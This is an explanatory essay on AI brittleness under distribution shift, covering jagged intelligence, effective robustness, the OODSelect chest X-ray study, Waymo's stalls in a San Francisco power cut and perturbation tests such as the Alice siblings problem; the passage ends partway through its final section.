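# Brittleness in unfamiliar situations, and whether it shows that current AI is immature

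## What brittleness and immaturity mean

AI systems that do expert work can still fail when a situation differs a little from the ones they learned from. In the summer of 2025, systems built by Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school students. A few months later, as The Indian Express reported, a software engineer in Sri Lanka named Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would be good advice for almost any other errand at that distance, but he needed to drive to get the car to the shop.

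Other models made the same mistake. When a similar question about a car wash spread online in February 2026, the firm Opper tested 53 models on it, and 42 recommended walking, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*.

Researchers use "brittleness" to mean a sharp loss of performance when a situation changes in a way that a competent person would handle easily. They disagree about what it shows. Current AI may be immature, in which case its odd mistakes will fade as a small child's do. The mistakes may instead come from how developers build these systems, and last until developers build them differently. Or brittleness may be many separate gaps rather than a single weakness, with each gap closing when somebody works on it. These views lead to different forecasts, so we can test them against evidence if the terms are clear.

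### How a model learns, and from what

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review, describes the basic training step. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Developers repeat this over a vast body of web pages, books and transcripts. They then train the network further on conversations that human workers have rated and on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

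Such a system has to learn the rules of arithmetic or grammar from examples, because nobody programs them in, so what it learns depends heavily on which examples it gets and how many of each. The range of cases a system learned from, together with their frequencies, is its *training distribution*. A case that appears rarely or never in this distribution is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. *Distribution shift* occurs when the cases a system handles in use differ from those it learned from.

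Nobody outside the company can inspect a commercial model's training distribution, but anyone can inspect that of the model Bhatia (2026) built for *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*. The model plays the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap, in which the player slides tiles until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The first sixteen symbols give the starting board, each later one names the tile that moves next, and a full stop marks the end. A conventional algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and a small GPT (the type of network that ChatGPT uses) learned to continue the resulting sentences.

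The model reproduced the algorithm's exact moves on 2,996 of 3,000 boards it had not encountered before, and it solved two of the other four with different moves. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that was stuck. It did the same with a board that was already solved. It was also highly confident in its first wrong moves, giving them a probability of over 97 percent.

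The training distribution explains this failure. Only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards most likely include none. Every solution in the training data did pass through a board one move from finished, at the end of the sequence, and the trained model handled such boards correctly at the end of nearly 3,000 test games. It had not seen such a board at the start of a sequence, though. A person would recognise the same situation, but the network, having learned from sequences, apparently treated it as a different one.

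A toy model trained on only one puzzle probably exaggerates the effect, since a commercial model trains on far more varied material. But it shows that the same training can produce both near-perfect skill and a ridiculous failure.

### Degrees and kinds of novelty

It is hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a large model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and avoids it by using a small model, trained from scratch on stories that GPT-4 had generated and that should contain no typing errors. The experimenters then put one typing error into each of a chosen share of the words. The text is familiar when no words are altered and becomes stranger as the share increases. Novelty in general is also a matter of degree, and "OOD" is shorthand for the most unfamiliar cases.

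Unfamiliarity also comes in several kinds. New *wording* changes how a task is phrased but not the task itself. New *values* put an unfamiliar number or name into a familiar task. A new *combination* joins known parts in an arrangement that training did not include. New *rules* change what counts as a right answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a small example. A model learns to take the string APPL, replace each letter with the one thirteen places along the alphabet (NCCY), and then move the first letter to the end (CCYN). After this training, APPL is a familiar input, and PALP is a new combination of the same letters. APPY contains a letter that the training string lacked, and the paper labels this case out-of-distribution. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) goes further by changing the rules. It uses esoteric programming languages, which have little in common with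 the mainstream ones that fill the training data, and takes results in the mainstream languages as the familiar baseline.

New wording is usually the mildest of these changes for a person, but it can be hard for a model. *GLARE* (2026) reports on Gemma 2 9B, a small language model, after it was tuned to turn plain questions into database queries. On 182 questions that only rephrased familiar ones, the model produced the exact expected query 45.1 percent of the time. It got 12 percent of informally worded questions right and none of those with a double negative. Yet it scored 100 percent on two types of query that required combining known fragments in ways it had not seen in training. Exact match is a harsh measure, since two different queries can return the same answer, but the order of difficulty still differs from what a person would find.

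A model can perform well even on a plainly unfamiliar case. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that learned simple rules in which each word-like token fills a role. In some of the training sets, a given token always took the same role, and the test then swapped the roles. Models trained this way on a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed the swapped test, but those trained on a larger vocabulary passed. The swap was equally unfamiliar to both groups, but the greater variety in the second group's data had apparently led those models to learn the rule itself, while the first group had learned only how particular tokens were used. A model is therefore "brittle" only if its performance drops on such "out-of-distribution" cases.

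### What does not count as brittleness

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of speech software that understands a sentence spoken by someone from New York City but not the same sentence spoken by someone from Appalachia. The example meets all three conditions required for brittleness: the software performs well on a familiar version of the task, it performs poorly on a changed version, and the change would hardly trouble a human listener.

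Ordinary error is how often a system goes wrong on familiar cases. Lohn (2020) pointed out that image classifiers and speech recognisers fail far more often than the systems engineers normally certify for critical uses, even on inputs drawn perfectly from the training distribution. A system that gets one answer in ten wrong everywhere is unreliable but not brittle, because brittleness requires the error rate to jump when something changes. A single screenshot of a failure is weak evidence of brittleness because it does not show how the system does on the ordinary version of the question.

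Brittleness also differs from lack of knowledge. A model whose training ended in June cannot name the winner of an August election, and neither could a well-informed person who had seen no news since June. If supplying the missing fact fixes the failure, the cause was probably ignorance. In Weeraman's case no fact was missing, since any chatbot can state that a car has to be at the repair shop to be repaired there.

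A changed problem may also be harder. If it needs more steps, a lower score may reflect the extra work, and people's scores would drop as well. Bhatia's puzzle is useful here because the change made it easier, and the boards that the model failed were the easiest that exist.

The human standard in the definition is awkward because it depends on which people one chooses and what they are used to, and because competent people can also fail in unfamiliar situations. But without some such standard, every failure on anything new would count as brittleness, including failures on problems that nobody can solve.

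### From expert systems to language models

The term "brittle" is much older than the systems it now describes. In the early 1980s the most prominent AI programs were expert systems, which applied hand-written knowledge in one narrow field. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had foreseen, and he blamed a lack of common sense. In a 1983 passage quoted by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) in *CYC*, he wrote that such programs "usually do not recognize their own limitations", which is also true of Bhatia's puzzle solver. Lenat tried to solve the problem with Cyc, a huge store of everyday knowledge. Lenat (1995) recalled planning to write a million statements by hand, starting in 1984, with "little chance of success" but no alternative in sight. Machine learning made the hand-written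 rules unnecessary, but the new systems were weak where training examples were missing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within their training distribution and tend to break down outside it, as he recalls in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM. Cummings used the word for driverless cars that lose the lane markings under snow, and Mitchell now uses it for chatbots that answer a question in one wording but struggle with it in another.

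### Jagged intelligence

A model is brittle when it does a task well but fails once the task is changed. People often confuse this with unevenness across many tasks. The best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1 percent right, against 90.1 percent for people, according to R&D World's summary of the Stanford AI Index for 2026. That result shows a weak skill. The model would be brittle if it read ordinary clocks well but failed when the hands changed colour.

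This unevenness is usually called *jagged intelligence*, which means performing far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others that people find similar or easier. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the term to a post on 25 July 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. Ethan Mollick replied that he had used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a paper he co-wrote in 2023. Karpathy's examples included 2024 models that could solve complex mathematical problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger.

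In a post titled *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy contrasted models with people, whose abilities are "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". He returned to the point in a podcast quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Jagged Intelligence of Humans*, saying that talking to a model felt like talking to a brilliant PhD student and a ten-year-old at once. He said people don't show this combination because human abilities are "more coupled".

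The contrast needs some qualification. People are uneven too, as Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, note, and so these researchers at Google DeepMind measure a model against the human pattern. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

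They cap the result for each task, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one enormous strength does not dominate the index. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values across tasks. A model scores zero if it beats people by the same margin at every task or trails them by the same margin at every task.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with just two tasks, competition mathematics and a set of visual puzzles, so J is half the distance between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on the mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, and J fell to 0.91. J fell because the puzzle score rose more than the mathematics score, but the index can't show whether that was due to a general advance or to someone training the model on puzzles of that sort.

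### What can be immature

Calling AI immature implies that it will improve the way Karpathy described people growing. A child who is bad at planning will probably be better at it in five years, along with nearly everything else, even without a course in planning.

A released model does not mature in this way, because its developers set the weights in training and freeze them at release. The model can use what is in the current conversation, and the software around it may store notes, but neither changes the weights. A line of models, in which each release improves on the last, can be at an early stage, and so can the method developers use to make them. The dispute is over whether abilities in such a line rise together.

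Engineers use "immature" in another sense, to mean that a technology isn't ready for a particular use. NASA grades a technology from 1 to 9 by how far its makers have demonstrated it. Level 6 means a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and level 7 means a prototype has worked in the real one. Cummings applied the scale to self-driving cars and put them at 6 because they worked in sunny Arizona and California but not reliably in rain or snow. A low grade doesn't show whether more of the same work will make the technology ready, so one can agree that current AI is immature in this sense and still doubt that it will mature. Cummings herself had this doubt about self-driving cars. She called such systems too immature to deploy and also held that machine learning fundamentally lacks the reasoning from context that they would need.

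### Three readings and their predictions

The *early-stage reading* is that brittleness will fade across situations as present methods develop. Karpathy took roughly this view in 2024, when he wrote that he thought the failures were "not fundamental issues". The reading relies on *transfer*, in which training a model on some tasks improves its performance on others it wasn't trained for.

The *fixed-limit reading* holds that brittleness comes from the present method and will remain until developers replace that method. Marcus and Cummings make similar arguments. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is "very fundamental", which lends the view some support.

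On the *piecemeal-repair reading*, each gap closes when developers train for it, but this brings little improvement on gaps they have not worked on. In the Indian Express article, François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, says that AI has "a lot of different skills" rather than general intelligence. Karpathy's later remarks, reported in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, also fit this reading. He said progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train directly on the result. Cummings called closing gaps with ever more examples "finger-in-the-dyke engineering".

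These readings can be tested only if "the present method" has a definite meaning. Here it means training a neural network on many examples and on graded attempts at problems, then using it with its weights fixed. This definition covers models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Under a narrower definition, such as pure next-word prediction, a defender of the fixed-limit reading could attribute every success since about 2024 to a new method.

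| | Next model generation | Tasks nobody trained for | Larger scale, same method | Change of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early stage** | The loss on changed situations shrinks across most kinds of change, including ones that nobody has publicised | Performance rises along with trained tasks, perhaps after a delay | The loss keeps shrinking as models and data grow | May speed things up, but brittleness fades without it |
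| **Fixed limit** | Scores on familiar cases rise; a large loss on unfamiliar ones remains | Performance stays poor, however good the model is at trained tasks | Failures get rarer as training covers more cases, then reappear just as sharply beyond them | The right change cuts the loss in many situations at once |
| **Piecemeal repair** | Gaps that developers worked on close; the others hardly move | Little gain, except on tasks close to trained ones | Helps where the added data happen to cover a gap | Helps where developers apply it to a gap, with little spread to others |

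The next model could get Weeraman's question right under all three readings. The question became well known, and any developer could have added a few hundred like it to the training data. A corrected answer to a famous failure is therefore very weak evidence, though it is the kind people cite most often.

The column on untrained tasks is more informative. A broad gain there would favour the early-stage explanation, since the fixed-limit and piecemeal-repair explanations both predict little improvement. Those two differ on what would happen if the method changed. A broad gain under the present method would immediately count against a fixed limit, but confirming such a limit would require building a replacement and showing that the brittleness went away with the old method. Until someone does that, a long run of failures on unfamiliar tasks fits a fixed limit and piecemeal repair about equally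 well.

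## Measuring the loss when real data differ from training data

To tell brittleness from ordinary error, a tester has to know how a system does on both familiar and changed cases. Image recognition researchers have had a lot of practice at this because they have large collections of labelled photographs and hundreds of models to compare.

### Choosing a shift and a comparison

The tester first chooses a shift that occurs in use, such as a new hospital, a new camera or a later year. The tester then measures the model's accuracy on examples from the training distribution that it wasn't trained on, and on the shifted cases. The difference is the loss. A loss of ten points means little by itself, so the tester also measures the loss for other models and, if possible, for people on the same two sets.

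The measured loss can depend on how the test data differ from the training data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. In some tests they altered existing photographs by adding noise, blur or simulated fog, and in others they used unedited photographs from a different source. Many of the models had been trained to withstand alterations, but this training mostly did not help with the unedited photographs. A developer who wants to know how a model will handle next year's photographs should therefore test it on newer photographs rather than on altered old ones.

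Building a test from one model's mistakes is also risky. The test set ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a network named ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set, while scores rose steeply among stronger models. The sudden change at ResNet-50's level came from how the photographs were selected.

A shifted test set may simply be harder for everyone, so models' results should be compared with people's. Other researchers had built ImageNetV2 by repeating the procedure for ImageNet's original test set with new photographs. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about as accurate on the new set as on the old one. All 78 models without special training did worse on the new set, so any added difficulty affects mainly machines.

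### Effective robustness

Models that do well on familiar data usually do well on shifted data too, so a high score on shifted data may only show that a model is good in general. Taori and colleagues separated the two with a measure called *effective robustness*, which is the model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that its familiar score would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here f is the model, acc₁ is its accuracy on familiar data, and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data. The function β predicts acc₂ from acc₁. To find β, the tester plots acc₂ against acc₁ for many ordinary models and fits a line through the points.

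Suppose the line is β(x) = 1.1x − 19, in percentage points. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Loss | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 75 | 5 | 69 | +6 |
| Model B | 90 | 78 | 12 | 80 | −2 |
| Model C | 90 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| People | 95 | 95 | 0 | 85.5 | +9.5 |

Model B gets more of the shifted cases right than model A, so a buyer who cared only about those cases should choose B. But A does better on them than its accuracy on familiar data would suggest, while B does slightly worse than its own accuracy would suggest. Model C has an effective robustness of zero, and its accuracy still falls by ten points on the shifted cases. An effective robustness of zero therefore means that a model is as brittle as other models with similar accuracy on familiar data, which may be very brittle.

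A model's effective robustness can also rise while its accuracy falls. If a developer retrained model B and its scores fell to 75 on familiar data and 70 on shifted data, its effective robustness would rise to +6.5, because the line predicts a shifted score of only 63.5 for a model that scores 75 on familiar data. But its accuracy on shifted data would be eight points lower than before. Something similar happened with models trained on images containing tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes. On a test with neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without the treatment. Taori and colleagues therefore call a treatment useful only if it improves both effective robustness and accuracy on shifted data.

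In real studies, the line is straight only after researchers stretch the accuracy scale near both ends. They do this before fitting the line because accuracy cannot go above 100 percent.

### Accuracy on the line

The measure works only if ordinary models fall on a line, and older theory gave no reason to expect this. Its limits on how far the two accuracies could differ were so wide that two models with equal scores on familiar data could have very different scores on shifted data. In the late 2010s, researchers began to rebuild well-known test sets such as ImageNet's. The models they tested scored clearly lower on the new versions, but a model's old score predicted its new one almost perfectly.

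Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how far this pattern extended. They trained many different models on the same data, tested each on familiar and shifted data, and plotted the two scores against each other, using more than 3,000 models in all. R² measures how well a line fits the points, and is 1 when the line predicts every point exactly. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a rebuilt version. It was 0.984 for 162 models trained to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018.

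Even methods from before the rise of neural networks fell on the same line. Making a network larger, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

This result fits the early-stage reading fairly well, since ordinary progress on familiar data also improved performance on unfamiliar data that nobody had trained for. But the models remained as brittle as one would predict from their scores on familiar data.

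One exception to the pattern involved medical images. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on tissue from a hospital not in the training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar images scored anywhere from about 50 percent, the same as guessing, to 95 percent at the new hospital. A developer could not have used accuracy on familiar images to tell which of these models were safe to use there.

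Only broader training data raised effective robustness on several natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' tests, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 categories of image instead of the usual 1,000 came out 2.1 points above the line, and one trained on a billion Instagram photographs came out 1.5 points above it. Quantity alone did not explain the gains, because two networks trained on the same Google collection of 300 million images came out 1.1 points above the line and 0.23 points below it. Miller and colleagues also got mixed results. Training first on ImageNet put models on a different line for identifying animals in photographs from new wildlife cameras, but not for classifying satellite images. All these models date from 2021 or before, and many later systems learned from much broader data, so the size of the gains is out of date even if the direction is right.

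To study what the drop consists of, *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each image by how much it shows features that a model has learned to connect with the wrong category. For example, a model may connect a background of sea with ships. Models make more mistakes on images with high scores, and shifted test sets contain more of these images. On this account, much of the drop comes from a larger share of images that would have confused the model in familiar data too. The failure is still brittleness if people have no trouble with the same images.

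Teney and colleagues reported in 2023 that some real datasets show patterns other than this line, including a falling line, when the tester compares a more varied set of models. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes how Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo questioned whether tests on which the line holds are good tests. A model can rely on a misleading feature without losing accuracy if that feature happens to work in both the familiar and the shifted data.

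### OODSelect and the chest X-rays

Salaudeen then worked with a group at MIT on OODSelect, a method that looks for groups of shifted cases on which models that score better on familiar data do worse. A rising line conceals these groups. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented the method, and MIT publicised it in January 2026.

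In one of their medical tests, 1,800 models learned from four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. The experimenters then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, from a single institution, and recorded which models got each X-ray right. As expected, models that did better on familiar X-rays also tended to do better on the new ones. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.85, where 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly.

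OODSelect searches these records for a group of X-rays, of a preset size, on which the correlation is as low as possible. There are too many possible groups to try them all, so the program gives each X-ray a weight between 0 and 1 and computes the correlation with those weights. It then repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the weights to lower the correlation. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the preset size, and the X-rays that end up with weights near 1 form the group.

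With so much freedom, the search might pick up chance patterns in particular models' results. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore ran it on 60 percent of the models, used another 20 percent to choose among the results, and computed the final correlations on the remaining 20 percent. They also compared OODSelect's groups with random groups and with the X-rays that models most often got wrong.

| X-rays in the group | Correlation, OODSelect's choice | Correlation, random choice | Correlation, most often misread |
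|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 (all) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The correlation was still clearly negative at 55,000 X-rays, or 77 percent of the collection, although the paper gives it as −0.46 in one place and −0.60 in a chart. The difficulty of the X-rays does not explain the result, because the reversal was much weaker or absent on the X-rays that models misread most often. When the experimenters ran the search on some families of network and checked it on others, the reversal weakened but did not disappear.

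A model can do worse on a group that makes up most of the X-rays and still do better on the whole collection. In this example, again with invented numbers, two models read the same 100 X-rays. Model A gets 50 right out of a group of 70 and 12 out of the other 30, for a total of 62. Model B gets 47 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, for a total of 71. B scores higher overall because it gets 12 more right in the smaller group and only 3 fewer in the larger one. Anyone who saw only the totals would choose B without knowing that A was slightly more accurate for the group that includes most of the patients.

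The experiment measured a correlation, across many models, between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on a subset of the new data. A correlation of −0.98 means that accuracy on the subset falls very regularly as familiar accuracy rises, but the fall could be thirty points or one, and the single best model on familiar data need not be the worst on the subset. The press account, Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, made the finding sound worse. In it, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads the MIT group, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data.

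OODSelect also chooses its X-rays after seeing which models got them right, so a hospital can't use it to recognise a risky patient in advance unless the chosen X-rays have something visible in common. Some of them did, as models with better overall performance did worse on patients with disorders of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients whose central chest cavity was enlarged. But the make-up of the chosen X-rays differed only modestly from that of the whole collection. By the paper's count, one label for pleural disorders applied to 68 percent of the chosen X-rays and 61 percent of the whole collection, a gap too small to sort patients by.

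Not every dataset contains a large group of this kind. In a test where models had to recognise objects in sketches, OODSelect could find a group of only about 250 images out of 3,929 with a clearly negative correlation, and the correlation was only just clearly negative. The preprint's abstract said that the rising line is "often" a product of lumping different cases together, but the published abstract of Salaudeen and colleagues uses the softer "can be", which fits the results better.

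The experiment also leaves open whether newer systems have the problem. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, on the chosen X-rays, the correlation was strongly positive, at 0.94. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because they don't know what data the models were trained on. The familiar and shifted X-rays may have been equally new to the models, or both may have been in the training data.

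### Driverless cars in a power cut

Driverless cars face the same problem outside the laboratory. Since Cummings graded them in 2021, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has grown to giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week.

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

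The cars had a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would also sometimes request confirmation before crossing. This had worked in smaller power cuts. On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that the requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the jams. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

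Waymo's account leaves out how often the cars got stuck. Fast Company later reviewed public records. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of that review, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Dividing the 1,600 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, since a car can also stop away from a dark junction, and ordinary traffic was badly jammed too.

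These cars were familiar with single dark junctions, but not with hundreds at once while the whole fleet relied on one support service. Human drivers can also hesitate at a dark junction, but they don't all have to wait for the same office to answer. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars in the right order. Repeatedly testing one car at one junction would have missed these problems.

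Waymo's repair was specific to the problem. The company began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would hesitate less at dark junctions, and said it would revise its confirmation rules and emergency procedures. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could combine dark junctions with blocked roads and failed phone networks, and information about power cuts would help with only part of that.

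Other rare events caused trouble in 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo cars ran out of battery in the gridlock on the Fourth of July, and also mentions a recall over flooded roads and difficulties in construction zones. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several cars stalled in November when heavy rain flooded the city's streets. The water was up to three feet deep in places, which would also stop a human driver, but most people would probably turn round before blocking the road.

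This sequence is only weak evidence of piecemeal repair, in which a new gap appears after each fix. None of the later events was a large power cut, so they don't show whether the repair worked. The fleet was also growing, which would produce more incidents even if each car became more capable.

### A good average and a bad rare case

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, a period that includes the power cut. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. They had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

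Waymo calculated these figures itself, and they depend on how it estimates the human rate. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to account for unreported crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, instead removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

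The independent figure is also an average of widely varying results. The crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the cars had not yet driven much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the cars did not use freeways during the study and often drove empty, so fewer people were in them to be hurt. Still, two methods found a large advantage. Software also does not seem to have caused many of the worst crashes. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes through mid-2025, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

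These crash rates are compatible with what happened in the power cut, partly because rare conditions carry so little weight in an average. In an invented example, a fleet drives 10 million miles in ordinary conditions, with 1 crash per million miles where people would have 4. It also drives 10,000 miles in a rare condition, with 100 crashes per million miles where people would have 10. The fleet has 11 crashes in total, and people driving the same miles would have about 40. Its crash rate is 73 percent lower than people's overall and ten times as high in the rare condition. No public data show that Waymo's cars crash more than people in rare conditions, but a good overall rate could not rule it out.

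The other reason is that a crash rate counts only crashes. A car that stops at a dark junction and blocks an ambulance does not raise the rate if it hits nothing. An average per mile is also the same whether 1,600 stops are spread over a year or happen in one city on one day, though the second is much worse for the fire service. According to GSMinfo, the San Francisco mayor's office now holds that robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions and fail in unusual ones, and it keeps them away from large events. To check that view with numbers, the city would need the rate of long stops in each kind of unusual condition and the rate for human drivers on the same streets on the same day.

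## Changing problems that a model already solves

A tester can create an unusual case for a language model by taking a problem that the model already solves and changing one thing about it. Researchers call this a *perturbation test*. A city, by contrast, can compare how robotaxis perform in ordinary and unusual conditions only after the unusual conditions have happened.

### Building the test

Suppose a model can work out what Ana pays for 4 pens at 3 euros each. The tester can change her name, change the numbers, or mention the price before the number of pens. None of these changes affects the method, so a model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version. The tester can also change a rule, such as by making every second pen free. The right answer then changes from 12 euros to 6, and the test shows whether the model applies the new rule.

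The changed problem has to be as hard as the original. Replacing 4 pens with 6 is harmless, but replacing them with 4,786 makes the multiplication harder, and the free pens add a step. A tester can check whether a change makes the problem harder by giving both versions to people, or by testing the extra step separately.

Each version also needs many runs, because a chatbot's output is partly random and its answer to the same question may change. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked every model the car-wash question once and then ten more times. Eleven models answered correctly on the single run, but only five of them did so on all ten later runs. Even ten correct answers out of ten leave some doubt, since a model that is right 75 percent of the time will get a perfect score in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs.

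### Telling a difference from noise

Suppose a model gets version A right on 18 of 30 runs and version B on 12 of 30. The rates are 60 and 40 percent, but chance could produce a gap of this size. The *standard error* measures how much the gap would typically vary if the tester repeated the whole experiment:

SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n )

Here p_A and p_B are the two success rates, and n is the number of runs of each version. With 30 runs each, the standard error is √(0.24/30 + 0.24/30) ≈ 0.126, or 12.6 percentage points. A range extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap would contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 such experiments.

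| Runs of each version | A correct | B correct | Measured gap | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 12 | 20 points | −5 to 45 |
| 60 | 36 | 24 | 20 points | 2 to 38 |
| 300 | 180 | 120 | 20 points | 12 to 28 |

With 30 runs the range includes zero, so the model may be equally good at both versions. With 60 runs it barely excludes zero. The formula is less accurate when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent, but a gap between 5 and 95 percent over 60 runs is far too large to be due to chance.

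Testers can still be misled if they run several versions of a problem and compare the best result with the worst. With four versions, this comparison will appear to show a real gap about one time in five even if the model is equally good at all of them. Testers can avoid this by using a stricter significance threshold or by comparing those two versions on a fresh set of runs.

More runs can't make up for a lack of different problems, though. Running the pen problem 1,000 times gives a very precise success rate for that problem but almost no information about how well the model does arithmetic in general.

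### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. In general the answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, and the number of brothers doesn't matter.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) called this the "Alice in Wonderland" problem. They made four versions with different numbers, none above 7, and asked for the answer in several ways, including one that encouraged the model to think carefully. They ran each combination of model, version and wording at least 30 times.

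Most models did badly. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o was right 59 percent of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51 percent and GPT-4 48 percent, while most others stayed below 40 percent and many never solved the problem. GPT-4 was brittle rather than merely unreliable, because over 60 runs per version its success rate was close to zero on one version and close to 100 percent on another, although only the numbers in the problem had changed.

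To check whether the models lacked a skill that the problem needs, such as adding small numbers or keeping track of a family, the experimenters kept the opening sentence and changed the question. In separate controls, they asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition. Models that had almost always failed the original did well on these controls, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models therefore had the separate skills but did not reliably combine them.

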